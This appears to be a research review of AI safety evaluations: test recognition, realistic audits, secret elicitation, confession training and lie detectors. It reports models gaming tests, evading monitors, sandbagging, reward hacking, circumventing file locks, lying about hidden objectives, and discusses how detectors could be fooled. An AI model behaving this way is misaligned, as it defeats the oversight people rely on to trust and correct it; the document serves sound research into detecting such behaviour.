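Recognition could hide a rate as high as Sol's only if Astra recognised the test in slightly more than 99.5% of runs. Astra mentioned an evaluation in at most about half of Apollo's samples, so it would have to have recognised the test without saying so in nearly all the others. That is possible but a strong assumption, so at least part of the improvement on this task is probably real.

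Apollo was more cautious. It had only three days for testing, and concluded that because the model recognised the tests so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. The calculation above also applies to only one of Apollo's six scenarios. A model might recognise the most tempting scenarios most easily, in which case its behaviour in the others would be a poor guide to how it acts when really tempted.

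Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outsiders only when it rightly believed they weren't real, the test is much weaker evidence of what Astra would do on the real internet.

But a model can wrongly believe that an environment is simulated. According to AISI, models from other companies did this in earlier security incidents: they stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond their instructions. A model that is willing to harm simulated victims may therefore harm real ones by mistake. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much the belief affects Astra's actions. Until it knows, evaluators can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests and correct for the difference.

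### Making tests harder to recognise

If recognising a test distorts its results, the obvious remedy is to make the test more realistic. After the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic called the problem an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, although it still considered its overall safety assessment sound.

Making a scenario realistic is hard because it has to be plausible to the model, and some of the model's beliefs are false. For example, models are often confused about the current date, so a scenario with the right date can look suspicious. Hobbhahn describes a test for OpenAI's o4-mini series that involved a successor system. The model would not accept that o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so his team had to change the whole scenario.

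*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) trained a probe to score prompts on a scale from test-like to typical of real use, then had a language model rewrite existing test prompts to sound more natural while keeping the task the same. The rewriting raised the average score by 30%. Across the models tested, deceptive answers fell by about 12% on average and honest answers rose by about 5%.

The experiment with edited reasoning would suggest the opposite. If models behave well because they recognise tests, a less recognisable test should uncover more deception.

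Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found a similar pattern for *reward hacking*, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible programming tasks. They gave Petri's auditor a real codebase to draw on when inventing scenarios, and ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and type of misbehaviour. When the auditor was the model Grok 4.5, average reward hacking scores were lower with the codebase than without it, falling from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other on a scale from 1 to 10. When the auditor was GPT-5.6 Sol, scores were close to the minimum with or without the codebase. Judges rated the scenarios as more realistic only in the two cases where reward hacking fell, with ratings rising from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5. Ratings for most other scenarios were already high and barely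 changed.

More realism might have made the models behave better if they had previously cheated because the task looked like a game. But the auditor may simply have built its scenarios around the codebase and so created less temptation to cheat. Slater and colleagues had considered beforehand that a fixed codebase might limit the auditor's freedom to find the behaviour. Their other results show that scores depend heavily on the auditor. When they gave it records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark, reward hacking scores rose for every pair of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase.

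Rewriting a prompt or changing the auditor's materials therefore changes the situation as well as how easily the model can recognise it as a test. The experiment with edited reasoning kept the situation the same, so it is better evidence of how recognising a test affects behaviour. The studies of realism are more useful as a warning that a model may score low only because the test gave it little reason to misbehave.

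### Continuing a real session

An auditor can take over a real situation instead of inventing one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from 100 public records of people working with a programming assistant. A language model chose a natural place to cut each record. From there, an auditor model played the user and the tools and steered the work towards a chosen situation, while the target model wrote the assistant's side. The judges read the whole transcript but scored only what the target did after the cut.

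The researchers used three situations to look for *overeagerness*, which means going further than the user would want in order to finish a task:

- The target's login for publishing code fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file.
- The target has to edit a file and finds that it is locked.
- The user asks only questions, such as why a program is slow, and never requests a change.

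With three target models, this made 900 audits. To measure realism, a judge model compared 90 of the transcripts with other real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, the untouched sessions they came from 43% of the time, and scenarios that the auditor had built from scratch 29% of the time. No target stated outright that it was in a test, but targets voiced a suspicion in five of the 900 audits and in one of the 100 real sessions.

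These realistic tests still uncovered misconduct. The targets tried to get around the file lock in 87 to 94 of every 100 audits, depending on the model. They might have mistaken the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against changing locked files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits, once after acknowledging the rule as a "hard constraint".

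The method has not been tested on the hardest cases, though. Overeager models usually describe what they are doing as part of the job, often openly, so they may not want to hide it from an evaluator. A model that wanted to conceal something would have more reason to look for signs of a test. In addition, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which judged realism, is a smaller model than DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the targets. A transcript that fools a weaker model may not fool a stronger one, particularly if the stronger one can tell that it didn't write the earlier part of the session.

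Realism had a drawback here as well. The auditor was told to observe more than to provoke, and in some audits the target never came across the colleague's login details. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the matching rates of metagaming suggest that the simulation resembled real use. But it probably has the same limitation as the audits, because everyday tasks rarely offer the unusual opportunities to misbehave that worry evaluators most.

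### Whether realism can keep up

More capable models will probably notice smaller flaws, so evaluators who depend on realism will have to keep improving their tests. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy could make recognition less visible without reducing it. If evaluators revise a scenario until the model stops mentioning tests, they may believe the scenario has become realistic when the model still recognises it as a test but no longer says so.

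Defenders of realistic testing can reply that a model unable to tell tests from real use has to behave well in both or risk exposure. Evaluators don't need to fool it completely. If a model thinks there is a 10% chance it is being tested, and would lose a great deal if caught, it has a reason to behave well.

The argument is sound for a model that can never be confident it is in real use, but an average measure of realism doesn't establish that. Suppose a model can identify 5% of real sessions with certainty, perhaps because they contain years of work that no evaluator could fake, and can only guess about everything else. Its AUC for telling real use from tests would be

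0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525,

which is barely above chance. Yet it could misbehave in that 5% of real sessions and never in a test. The tests would need to include sessions as convincing as the most convincing real ones, and evaluators can't easily know which features the model relies on.

A model could also avoid exposure by misbehaving very rarely. If it did so at random in one session out of 10,000, it would have a 91% chance of passing 900 audits without an incident, even if it couldn't recognise any of them. A company with millions of users would still have hundreds of incidents in every few million sessions.

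Companies can also monitor how models behave in real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use among OpenAI's checks, alongside fixed tests and auditing agents. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools. A model that behaves well only when it expects a check then has a reason to behave well in real use too, provided that the monitor would catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found in its own experiments that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to try.

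## Drawing out a model's secrets with questions, prefilled answers and activation readers

A behavioural test shows what a model does in one situation but not what it knows. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something can try to make it state the secret, or can look for it in the model's activations. To compare tools, researchers train a model to keep a secret, then give it to an auditor who doesn't know the secret. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise in which teams of researchers looked for an objective that the company had trained into a model. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench*. People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so later studies use language models as auditors.

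### Three secrets

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- The gender model, described earlier, hides what it knows about the user's gender (female in one version, male in another).
- The word model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- The instruction model receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction says.

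The training data for all three included refusals to answer direct questions about the secret. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It received one question, the model's answer and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. It had one guess for the gender or the word and five for the instruction. A judge model scored how close the best of the five came.

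Two of the most important tools are black-box methods. One is a prefill, which starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. The other is *user role-play*, in which the model writes the user's next message. The theory is that training taught the model to keep secrets only when it speaks as the assistant.

Other tools turn activations into words. The *logit lens* takes the activations from a middle layer and calculates which tokens the model would produce if it stopped computing there. *Token similarity* finds the tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate neural network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature comes with a short description, often based on the texts that activate it most, and the auditor reads the descriptions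 of the active features.

The table shows how well the auditor did when the question asked for the secret directly. The figures for the instruction are similarity scores, not shares of correct guesses.

| Tool | Gender | Instruction | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (question and answer only) | 50% | 13% | 1% |
| Logit lens | 66% | 21% | 4% |
| Token similarity | 58% | 52% | 3% |
| Sparse autoencoder (descriptions) | 87% | 26% | 1% |
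| Prefill | 95% | 96% | 4% |
| User role-play | 98% | 97% | 7% |

Prefills and role-play almost always revealed the gender and the instruction. Neither revealed the word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English token. The success rate rose when Cywiński and colleagues combined these tools with a request for the word in another language.

Among the activation readers, the sparse autoencoder was best at revealing the gender, and token similarity was best at revealing the instruction. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which to trust.

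Activation readers worked on the word model when the auditor asked for a hint instead of the word itself. The hints alone led to the right word 42% of the time, and adding the logit lens or token similarity raised this to about 85%. When the auditor asked for the word, the same two readers found it at most 4% of the time. A model needs the word to invent a hint, but it can refuse a question without using the word. The argument that a model must represent a secret to act on it therefore applies only while the model is acting on it. An auditor has to read the activations at that moment, which is difficult without knowing what the model uses the secret for.

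The way researchers train a secret into a model can also explain some of the success of activation readers. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models on little except the secret. The models' activations leaned towards it all the time, which made the readers look unrealistically good on the word model. The researchers later added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

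### AuditBench and training against confession

The models in *AuditBench* are harder targets. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The auditor didn't know what kind of behaviour to look for.

Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions with questions and prefills, and another model rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned from the original confessions as examples of what not to say, using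 *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky optimization). Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models.

The researchers then tried 50 new prompts and prefills on each model, and counted a confession whenever the model described its hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* reports that, before any training against confession, models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time and models trained on conversations about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. Imitation alone also reduced confessions, but by less.

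These models had *practice with feedback* against questions and prefills. The practice also worked on prompts they had never seen, so they had learned more than which specific prompts to refuse.

A model can reveal a secret behaviour without ever confessing to it. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model at length, use one additional tool and then name up to ten possible behaviours. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. With conversation alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, mostly because traits such as flattery appear in ordinary answers.

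| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefill, role-play or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefill, in batches | 51.6% |
| User role-play, in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |

In *text completion*, the model continues plain text without any chat formatting. In the batch versions, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the auditor received all the results.

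Prefills and role-play had almost always revealed two of Cywiński's secrets, but when the AuditBench auditor wrote them, they worked no better than conversation alone. The training against prefills may be partly responsible, but the auditor also used its tools badly. It often prefilled words that the model would probably have said anyway, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The improvement from batches suggests that this misuse accounts for much of the difference.

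Batches helped mainly with models taught from documents. On these models, text completion in batches identified the behaviour in 87% of runs when they had learned not to confess by imitation alone, and in 83% after KTO. Text completion suits them unusually well because they learned their behaviour from plain text and can reproduce similar text. For models taught from conversations and then trained with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a newer technique that examines what fine-tuning changed. The technique did much better than earlier tools on models taught from documents, but it too stayed near the baseline on models taught from conversations.

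Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that develops a hidden aim on its own. But such a model probably would not have read thousands of documents describing that aim, which is a reason to take the poor results on conversation-taught models seriously.

White-box tools, here steering and activation readers, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On models trained with KTO, the auditor's success rate was about 4 points lower with these tools than with conversation alone, although nobody had trained the models against them. The activation readers were run on 50 general prompts for investigating a model. A well-practised denial may not involve the hidden behaviour, just as the word model's refusals did not involve the word. The auditor also lost time to misleading output.

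Even a useful tool often gave the auditor only a clue. With the model that favours Anthropic staff, role-play in batches led to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for another, while conversation alone rarely did. The model had written user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of comparing how it treated people from different companies. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

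AuditBench's models had been trained against an interrogator but had not been told how the auditor's tools worked. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that models told about the audit method could mislead both black-box and white-box tools.

### Whether a model recognises words it didn't write

A prefill depends on the model continuing somebody else's words as if they were its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied *prefill awareness*, which they define as a model's ability to distinguish text it produced in the current conversation from text somebody inserted or edited. They measure *detection* by asking the model afterwards whether all of its earlier words were its own. *Resistance* means the model abandons the prefilled position and returns to its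 usual one, whether or not it mentions tampering.

A model may refuse to continue "I want to take over the world because" only because of the content, so Wang and colleagues used trivial choices, such as tea or coffee. They had a language model write 3,000 questions, removed duplicates to leave about 1,500, and phrased each question in seven ways. For each model tested, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025.

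The researchers then inserted text that Opus 4.5 had been told to write, arguing for the option it didn't prefer. The table shows how often the model later said that some of the words were not its own, first with ordinary insertions and then with insertions modelled on five of its normal answers.

| Inserted text | Ordinary insertion | Insertion that imitated its normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 34% | 6% |
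| Opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| A complete earlier answer | 9% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm when nobody had tampered with the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected even more of the inserted reasoning, 89%, but four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B, detected almost none.

These figures underestimate what Opus 4.5 could do, because it had to answer immediately with a single verdict. Wang and colleagues also tried letting it reason first, or explaining how prefills work and what to look for. Under the strongest version, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. But when they asked whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering, it detected less than before.

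#### Noticing and resisting

Across models and types of insertion, how often a model flagged prefills was almost unrelated to how often it resisted them, with a correlation of 0.08.

That number compares overall rates, so noticing and resisting could still be linked in individual conversations. When the researchers inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 both flagged and resisted it in about 24% of cases, only resisted it in 25%, only flagged it in 11%, and did neither in 40%. If the two were independent, it would have done both in about 17% of cases, so they were somewhat linked. But the researchers asked about tampering after the model had answered. A model that had just argued for one option and then chosen the other could use that contradiction as evidence of tampering, so resisting may have helped it notice the tampering, rather than noticing helping it resist.

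Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the inserted text. Having another model rephrase the text multiplied the odds of detection by almost five for Opus 4.5 but made little difference to resistance, which depended mostly on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be the model falling back on a strong habit.

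Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the inserted reasoning on 331 questions about ethics and dangerous goals, compared with 49% on trivial choices. But its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 0.67 to 0.53, close to chance. It usually treated the inserted words as a leading question or as its own mistake.

Prefills were less effective when the model knew about the method. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that somebody might have inserted text, resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the type of insertion, and detection rose by 24 to 28 points. The warning also explained that such text can push a model into positions it wouldn't endorse and told it not to let this happen, so the experiment combined knowledge with an instruction to resist.

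#### Misaligned transcripts and misleading clues

Evaluators also use much longer prefills. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 invented records of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission, and presented the agent's actions as the model's own. When asked after writing the next step, Opus 4.5 denied that the earlier messages were its own in 88% of cases. If a model behaves well here because it detects that it didn't start the misconduct, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that it would also stop misconduct it had started itself.

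However, the researchers had no comparable records of misconduct that Opus 4.5 had really committed, so they couldn't measure false alarms. A model that disowned all bad behaviour, including its own, would get the same score.

In harmless records, models often relied on clues that had little to do with authorship:

- Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said that it remembered "the whole thinking process".
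- The evaluation software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, which evaluators couldn't see in their normal view. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering, and removing them changed its verdicts on chat records by 24 percentage points.
- When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought somebody had inserted reasoning, it mentioned an odd structure 97% of the time. Usually this was a visible tag marking the start of the reasoning, which it rarely uses for casual questions.

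Evaluators could remove such clues, which would make prefills harder to notice. But a model that reacts to a stray tag has still recognised that particular test, and the results are less reliable however it did so.

A model may also react to a prefill without reporting it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain chat models were about each next token. The models were much more confident when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, even if the two texts sounded alike. They could also report a prefill when asked, but through a different internal mechanism. An evaluator who only asks the model whether it noticed a prefill could therefore miss an effect on its behaviour.

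Wang and colleagues tested preferences in models that had nothing to hide, so it is still unclear how well a prefill extracts a secret from a model that recognises prefills. Cywiński's success rates above 95% came from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3. The results for Gemma 3 suggest that models like these rarely notice inserted text, so these rates may not apply to newer models. Outside auditors may also have trouble using prefills at all, because fewer than a third of the 75 combinations of model and provider that Wang and colleagues tried supported them properly.

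### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can also train a model to answer direct questions honestly instead of tricking it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li (2025) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. Li then told the models to pursue a hidden objective alongside a user's task without a monitor catching them, and interrogated them afterward. The trained models revealed their hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. Without the training, the model lied and scored 0. The trained models confessed even under strong pressure not to, and the interrogations recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details.

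Admitting small factual errors carried over to admitting hidden objectives, which is encouraging. But the objectives came from the prompt, and a model following an instruction to keep a secret has less reason to lie than one with a lasting goal that disclosure would hinder.

OpenAI trains models to produce a *confession*, a second output after the main answer. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, graders judge the confession only for honesty, and the model earns more reward for admitting to cheating or sandbagging. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it gained by cheating. The model can know how confessions are scored without undermining the method, because the scoring favours the truth. The verifiability approach to interviews has a similar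 advantage.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. This appears to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half the runs, and 44% if it did so in 10% of them.

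Whether a model still confesses when it has a real motive to lie depends on its aims. The tip line protects a model's reward during training but not its aims. If a model confesses to an aim its developers oppose, they can retrain it to remove that aim. A model that was trying to keep the aim and foresaw the retraining would have a reason to lie, and the reward for confessing might not outweigh it, particularly in deployment, when the model receives no rewards. Neither Li's experiment nor OpenAI's tests included such a model. AuditBench also shows that further training can almost eliminate confessions, so the effects of honesty training might not last if later training happened to reward concealment.

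Honest models can also give wrong answers about themselves. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, with no planted secret, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, for instance by agreeing that it had a hidden objective. An auditor who treated each "yes" as proof would accuse an innocent model. Confessions about a specific action, such as altering a test file, are more useful than confessions about a general aim because the auditor can more easily check them against the record of what the model did.

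## Lie detectors for language models

A lie detector judges whether a model's statement is a lie using evidence such as the model's activations, its answers to unrelated questions or its written reasoning. Asking the model whether it lied doesn't help if it would lie again. Researchers usually call a false statement a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone.

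*Did you lie?*, by Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of AISI, compares four detectors. Two are probes, which depend on the model being unable to control its activations. The third looks for a pattern in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. A model could hardly fake that pattern without knowing what an honest one looks like. The last is a second model that reads the first model's chain of thought. It depends on the first model writing down what it hides from the user, so a model that knows about this reader could evade it by leaving the secret out.

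### How the four detectors work

The *linear probe* follows a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. To train it, researchers give the model simple factual statements, each with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They cut off the last five words of each statement and record the activations *a* at one layer for the last five tokens that remain. They then look for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

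*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w* · *a* + *b*)</sup>)

is close to 1 when the instruction was to deceive and close to 0 when it was to be honest. This procedure is called logistic regression, and *p* is the estimated probability of deception. To judge a new answer of *T* tokens, the researchers average over all of them:

*S* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*w* · *a*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*).

The probe flags the answer as a lie if *S* is above a threshold. AISI set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers to harmless requests. AISI also tried different layers and other kinds of classifier, and kept the combination that did best on a separate set of lies.

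The choice of threshold can greatly change the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. With a threshold that actually gave a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

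For the *did-you-lie probe*, the evaluator asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at the token where it answers yes or no. In training, the model is told to be honest, to lie and then admit it, or to lie and then deny it, and then says which country a famous city is in. Because the model answers "no" both when it is honest and when it denies a lie, the probe can't rely on the answer alone.

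The oldest of the four is the *unrelated-questions classifier*, which Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a suspicious statement, the evaluator asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it. For each question *i*, the evaluator calculates

*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each answer. A classifier then learns which patterns in the 50 numbers tend to follow a lie. The method needs the model's probabilities but not its activations. In the original study it reached an AUC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal, and it worked to some extent on kinds of lies that weren't in its training data.

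The *chain-of-thought judge* needs no training. AISI gave the judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, the whole conversation, including the tested model's reasoning, but removed the system prompt because it might contain an instruction to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and AISI counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. AISI chose this threshold by judgement rather than by tuning.

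### Models told to lie

The first test used trivia questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answered each question twice, once after an instruction that encouraged honesty and once after an instruction that led it to lie. There were 64 instructions of each kind. The lying instructions used pressure, role-play or a direct order, and half of them also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged, which makes the task harder for detectors that ask a follow-up question.

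AISI ran this test on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. This is encouraging because earlier evidence, such as poor results for similar probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had suggested that detection might get harder as models get stronger.

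One reason to be careful with this result is that the models had just read an instruction to lie. A more capable model may represent that instruction more clearly, so a probe could be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Another is that nobody asked the models to keep the lie out of their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that the judge may do worse on capable models that can control what they write in their reasoning.

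They also raise a problem that no study of lie detectors seems to have tested. A model that recognises such a trial could deliberately tell lies that are easy to detect and save subtler ones for real use, which would make the detector look better than it is. The model would gain by failing the trial, whereas a subject who wants to beat most other tests in this report tries to pass them.

### Models trained to lie

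For the second test, AISI trained 13 models on seven hidden behaviours. One model invents academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, another assumes the user is female, like Cywiński and colleagues' gender model, and a third deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. All 13 are versions of Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, two open-weight models that reason before they answer.

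The researchers described each behaviour in a system prompt and collected the original model's answers while it followed the prompt. After GPT-5.5 made small corrections to these answers, they fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt, so that it would behave the same way without being told to. The resulting models discuss their secret openly in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

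The detectors had to separate such denials from honest answers to similar questions. For example, the model with a secret about gender was also asked whether it knew the user's age or hair colour, which it didn't. AISI trained the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier separately for each of the 13 models, so they weren't out of date. The table compares the detectors' median balanced accuracy and AUC on trained lies with the same measures for the original Qwen models when told to lie.

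| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge did much better on the trained models, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82.

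The linear probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.52, barely better than chance. If it still classified 99% of honest answers as honest, it caught only about 5% of the lies. But its AUC was 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, and much of the problem was the threshold. If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for that AUC would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The did-you-lie probe had the same AUC and came close to that figure. Its advantage on these models therefore seems to be a threshold that carried over better, not better separation of lies from honest answers. An auditor could fix the linear probe's threshold only by testing it on known lies from the same model, and an auditor who had those would have little need for the probe.

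#### Why the judge had an advantage

AISI discarded every answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, because it needed to know that the trained models were lying and not just repeating a learned phrase they had no reason to doubt. Every remaining case therefore had the evidence in the text the judge would read, and the test excluded any model that kept the belief out of its reasoning.

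The judge's 0.82 therefore probably overestimates how well it would do on a model that hides things in its own way. The score is also well below 1, even though the evidence was always there to read. Some of the judge's apparent errors may come from wrong labels, since a sign of the belief in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model was lying.

#### Damage from training

The 13 models had practised a lie, but none had any information about the detectors, and AISI had not trained them to evade detection. The drop in accuracy is therefore no evidence about what a model could do if it had information about how a detector worked.

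To find out whether the training had caused the drop, AISI gave the original models the system prompts for the gender secret and ran the detectors on them. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. The linear probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did poorly on the prompted models too, so the experiment doesn't show that training harmed them. They seem to have failed because of the kind of lie, perhaps because they had learned from false statements about the world and the models were denying something about themselves.

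It is unclear why fine-tuning weakened the did-you-lie probe. A well-practised denial may no longer involve the internal conflict that a fresh lie does. Rovner's innocent men may be a loose human parallel, since they seemed to stop worrying about the comparison questions after answering similar ones twice. Whatever the reason, auditors worry most about hidden aims that a model acquires in training, and these are closer to the trained lies than to the prompted ones.

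Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that a detector gives auditors one more clue, and the stronger is that it can support claims such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model has a hidden goal". Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal, and an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the model has one or not. If a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 makes both kinds of error equally often, and it classifies the denial as honest, the chance of a hidden goal would fall from 50% to 35%. The best probe or classifier on the capable model GLM 5.1 reached 0.91 on prompted lies, which would reduce the chance to 9%. So even on prompted lies, which are the easier kind, a single result would not support the 5% claim.

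### Lies the detector hasn't seen

Lie detectors may perform disappointingly partly because researchers often train them on lies that somebody else wrote for the model. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to fix this by collecting about 200,000 labelled examples of statements that models produced themselves, in 12 settings that put them under pressure. In one, a chess program learned that it would be shut down and deleted if its rating exceeded a limit, and then chose a worse move. In others, models agreed with a user's mistake or represented a company with something to hide.

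They then fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer "Did you lie?" correctly about their own conversations. This resembles the confession training described earlier, but here the goal was to judge a transcript accurately. The researchers trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on the other half. On the trained kinds, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither more training nor more varied examples helped.

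The few successes on new lies suggest that the detectors had learned to recognize similar wording or situations more than lying itself. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on the chess program, which was pretending to be worse than it was. Both lies involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging.

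Another explanation, from Hopkins and colleagues, is that a model may lack information about what caused its answer. In one setting, they used examples to teach a model that a star marked the correct option in a multiple-choice question. When they then put the star next to a wrong option, the model chose it and defended the choice with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's influence, the explanation was sincere, and training could not teach the model to recognise it as a lie. The labels were also uncertain, and about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 checked them against all the available information.

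Larger models did well without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about the transcripts. Models did better when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" than when it was about themselves, perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character. However, some lies were easy to catch because the transcript contained an explicit instruction to lie.

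A subject can beat a detector that recognises only the kinds of lie in its training data by telling a different kind. To do this, the subject must know what the data covered but doesn't need to control its activations. Auditors who publish their training data may therefore make evasion easier than those who publish only their method do.

### The case for reading activations

The best results so far come from a capable model that reads text. But the deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that white-box methods are more promising in the long run.

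The team first objects that text-reading monitors have to be both capable and trustworthy. A clever justification may fool a weak monitor, and a strong one might have aims of its own. The team built a model that gave accurate safety judgements on almost everything except its own dangerous answers, which it always approved. A linear probe can't collude in this way because it has no aims.

The second objection is that the text may contain no evidence. As an example, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny the habit. A monitor that interrogated the model got only convincing denials. But a monitor that read enough of the model's physics answers could notice the word, which makes the example less persuasive. The objection is stronger for a model that has not yet acted on its secret.

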